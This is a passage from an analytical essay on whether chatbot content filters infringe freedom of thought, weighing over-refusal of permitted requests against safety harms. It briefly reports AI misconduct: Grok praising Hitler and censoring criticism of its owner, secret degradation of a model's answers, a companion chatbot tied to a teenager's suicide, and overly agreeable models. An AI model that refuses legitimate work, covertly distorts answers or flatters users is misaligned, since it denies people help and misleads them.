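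Her claim that private use is less dangerous is only partly true. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, told Index on Censorship in *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025) that extremist advice from a chatbot is "done in people's bedrooms", where nobody else can disagree with it, as someone might on social media. The same article describes a lawsuit by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after months of private conversation with a companion chatbot.

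Private answers can also become public, since a user can paste a draft into a post within seconds. One Techdirt reader objected that a chatbot's maker faces the same backlash as soon as someone posts a screenshot, and that the software can't tell a user exploring a viewpoint from one acting in bad faith.

De Cock's proposal works better if companies separate harms that depend on an audience from harms that don't. An insulting monologue or a one-sided political post does most of its harm when other people read it. Most drafts are never published, and the sites where the others appear can moderate them. Instructions for a weapon are dangerous as soon as one person has them, and encouragement to commit suicide harms the user directly. Private use is therefore a good reason to relax filters on comedy, erotica for adults and political argument, but not on weapons or self-harm.

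Companies already know that some answers are public. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, posts on the social network X, where in 2025 it praised Hitler and insulted Polish politicians. xAI could filter those posts more strictly than Grok's private conversations without guessing anyone's intentions. AI Dungeon has adopted a version of this idea and no longer bans players for what they write in private.

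### Do vague policies close off subjects?

De Cock relies on the 2024 test by Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama. But the chatbots in that test nearly always agreed to set out the arguments for a position, though they often refused to advocate it, so users could mostly still explore the subjects. A refusal to help still does some harm, because writing a case in one's own words is a useful way to think about it, but losing access to the ideas would do more.

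Vague rules may do more damage than strict ones, because a writer who doesn't know exactly what is forbidden may avoid the whole subject. Shaheed reports that scholars and students in several countries censor themselves because they fear arrest, violence or financial hardship, and suggests that the restricted flow of ideas could affect how people develop their thoughts. The effect is probably much weaker for chatbot users, who usually risk only a refusal, but nobody seems to have measured it.

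De Cock's alternative to refusals has a similar drawback. A student who asks for the best case against a policy and gets a balanced essay hasn't got what they asked for, and the company has still decided how they should approach the subject. Someone also has to decide which views deserve to be included. One Techdirt reader asked whether chatbots would have to present both sides of every issue, however dangerous or wrong one side was.

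### Withholding help and changing a mind

Shaheed describes three impermissible ways to alter thoughts. Coercion uses force or threats. Modification changes the brain directly, for example with drugs given without consent. Manipulation works through a person's psychology, often by exploiting an imbalance of power. An open refusal to write a joke for a comedian involves no threat or drug, and the comedian still has the idea that prompted the request. ODIHR adds that freedom of thought does not shield anyone from other people's ideas or everyday persuasion.

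A defender of De Cock can reply that leaving things out also influences people. Shaheed cites five experiments in the United States and India in which the order of search results shifted undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more. The voters could still have found the lower results, but many trusted the ones at the top. This is good evidence that a company can change opinions by choosing what to show. However, it applies best to a chatbot that presents one side without saying so, because a user who reads "I can't help with that" at least knows there is something else to look for.

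#### States and companies

The treaty binds states, but most chatbot filters belong to private companies. Human rights lawyers partly answer this by saying that states must also protect people from private interference. McCarthy-Jones wants the law to guard freedom of thought against corporations as well as governments. Radsch (2026), in *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI*, argues that there are no clear limits on how corporations may interfere with mental autonomy. That is a little too strong, because the European Union's AI Act prohibits some harmful manipulation. UN principles also give companies a responsibility to respect human rights. Shaheed recommends that technology companies examine how their products might violate freedom of thought, but a user can't take a company to court for ignoring this recommendation.

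Shaheed reports a warning that a government could use its supposed duty to create good conditions for thought as an excuse for propaganda and media control. The objection that companies aren't bound by the right to freedom of thought doesn't apply where the government writes the filter's rules, as China does with its "core socialist values". Even there, freedom of expression is probably the easier right to invoke, since it already covers seeking and receiving information.

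#### The company's own speech

AI companies may have a right to make their chatbots refuse requests. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the US Supreme Court held that social media platforms make expressive choices when they decide which posts to display, and that the First Amendment protects those choices. In *Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Étienne Brown thinks that training a chatbot is at least as expressive as choosing moderation rules. But Brown doubts the court's reasoning, because expressive conduct normally has to convey a message that an audience would recognise, and users may not see a refusal as the developer speaking.

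The law on chatbots themselves is unsettled. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues that the First Amendment covers AI-generated content, partly because people design the systems and write the prompts. In the lawsuit over the boy's death, Character.ai, the company behind the chatbot, asked the court to dismiss the case on free speech grounds. The judge refused in May 2025. The digital rights group EFF argued in a brief for the case that chatbot output can reflect the expression of both creators and users, and that users have a right to receive information.

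That last right mainly restrains governments, so it helps De Cock less than it might seem to. A law that banned a chatbot from discussing abortion would stop a willing company from answering the user, whereas nobody is stopping a company that chooses not to answer.

Brown illustrates a further difficulty with two imagined laws, one requiring chatbots to meet safety standards and the other requiring them to be politically balanced. Both laws violate the right to information if it means that governments should leave the flow of ideas alone, but governments may be obliged to pass both if the right means that they must keep citizens well informed. A user who invokes the right against filters could therefore end up with a law that requires more filtering.

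Companies can still be criticized for what they filter. Similarly, a newspaper may legally reject every letter from one political party, but readers can fairly call it biased.

### When a few models supply most writing tools

The simplest reply to De Cock is that people can use a different model. One Techdirt reader noted that her essay doesn't mention open models, which users can run and adjust themselves. Within days, AI Dungeon's players had a rival service built on an open model. But running a good model at home takes money and some skill, and many people never choose a model. The Future of Free Speech (2025) notes that companies are building generative AI into email, word processors, search engines and social media. Radsch argues that they do this to lock customers in, and that control of the defaults gives a handful of firms influence over people's imagination.

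Suppose a writer uses three tools, each of which wrongly refuses 5% of requests (the figures are invented). If the tools make their mistakes independently, all three will wrongly refuse about one request in 8,000 (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). If they run on the same model with the same filter and always make the same mistakes, all three will wrongly refuse one in 20. The number of products therefore matters much less than the number of independent decisions behind them. Real companies probably fall in between, because they use different models but worry about much of the same bad publicity.

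Market concentration also weakens the comparison with a friend. A friend who won't discuss a subject is a minor nuisance, because other friends will. A company whose model helps write a large share of a country's emails and essays has far more influence than any friend, so its refusals need a better justification.

Fewer refusals wouldn't remove this influence. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) associates chatbots that speak in a single, agreeable voice with harm to people's thinking, because users leave it to the software to compare viewpoints and notice gaps. It reports that people prefer overly agreeable models and trust them more. A chatbot that answered every question fluently could therefore replace more of its users' thinking than one that sometimes refused. McCarthy-Jones recommends adding some friction to decisions so that people stop to reflect on what they want. A filter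 is a poor source of this friction because it interrupts people based on the subject, whether or not they need to think again.

### When a filter acts without notice

Shaheed suggests four factors for deciding, case by case, whether an influence amounts to manipulation: consent, concealment, unequal power and harm. Commentators disagree about whether harm is necessary. One of his questions, whether the user learns when and why a company removed something, applies directly to filters. The table applies the four factors to an open refusal and to a hidden change in the answer.

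| Factor | Open refusal | Hidden change |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Users accept the company's terms, though few read them | Users can't agree to a change they don't know about |
| Concealment | Users see the refusal, but perhaps not the real reason | Users see an ordinary answer |
| Unequal power | The company sets the limit, but users can object or go elsewhere | Users have no reason to object or go elsewhere |
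| Harm | Lost time and help | Users may rely on a worse or one-sided answer |

A hidden filter does worse on every factor, but secrecy alone doesn't make it manipulation of thought. When Anthropic secretly weakened Claude Fable 5's answers about building language models, it risked spoiling people's work, but it wasn't trying to change their opinions. Google's altered pictures of the past came closer to manipulation because pictures can shape what people believe about history, though Google apparently didn't intend the errors. Radsch gives a more worrying example: Grok briefly censored unflattering mentions of Donald Trump and of Musk, its owner. A company that did this secretly would be hiding information to protect its owner's reputation, and users couldn't correct for it.

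Such omissions are harder to notice in built-in writing tools. A user sees a message when a chatbot refuses a request, but when a word processor stops suggesting certain endings to a sentence, the user sees only the suggestions that remain. A company could not sensibly put a notice beside every missing suggestion, but it could publish the list of subjects its writing assistant avoids and let users turn the assistant off.

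### A rights violation or a cost to justify

The stronger of the two conclusions that De Cock's argument could support is that filters violate the human right to freedom of thought. To reach it, she would have to show that the right binds the company or that a state is behind the filter, that the exchange with the chatbot legally counts as thought, and that a refusal alters the user's mind by impermissible means. Her premises don't establish any of these. This conclusion is most plausible when a state orders a chatbot to hide one side of a question and the user can't tell, and very implausible when a company openly declines to write a joke.

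The weaker conclusion is that filters make some kinds of thinking harder, so companies should have a good reason for each filter. De Cock's premises support this fairly well. Brainstorming with a chatbot is part of how some people think, and interrupting it can matter even if it isn't exactly like writing in a notebook. *Law, neuroscience, and authenticity by design* describes freedom of thought, which protects people from outside coercion, as the human rights foundation of cognitive autonomy. Cognitive autonomy is the ability to form judgments independently in digital environments. De Cock's complaint is about this ability, not coercion, so companies can weigh it against other people's safety, which they could not do with an absolute right.

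Counting the harm to users' thinking would raise the first section's cutoff for blocking, F/(F + M), where F is the harm of a false alarm and M is the harm of a miss. Suppose F is 1 when a company counts only the user's lost time, and 3 when it also counts the lost thinking. For a dangerous subject with M at 99, the cutoff rises from 1% to about 3%, so the company should still block requests that are very likely innocent. For an offensive joke with M at 4, it rises from 20% to about 43%, so many more jokes get through. If only the comedian will read the joke, M is lower and the cutoff should be higher.
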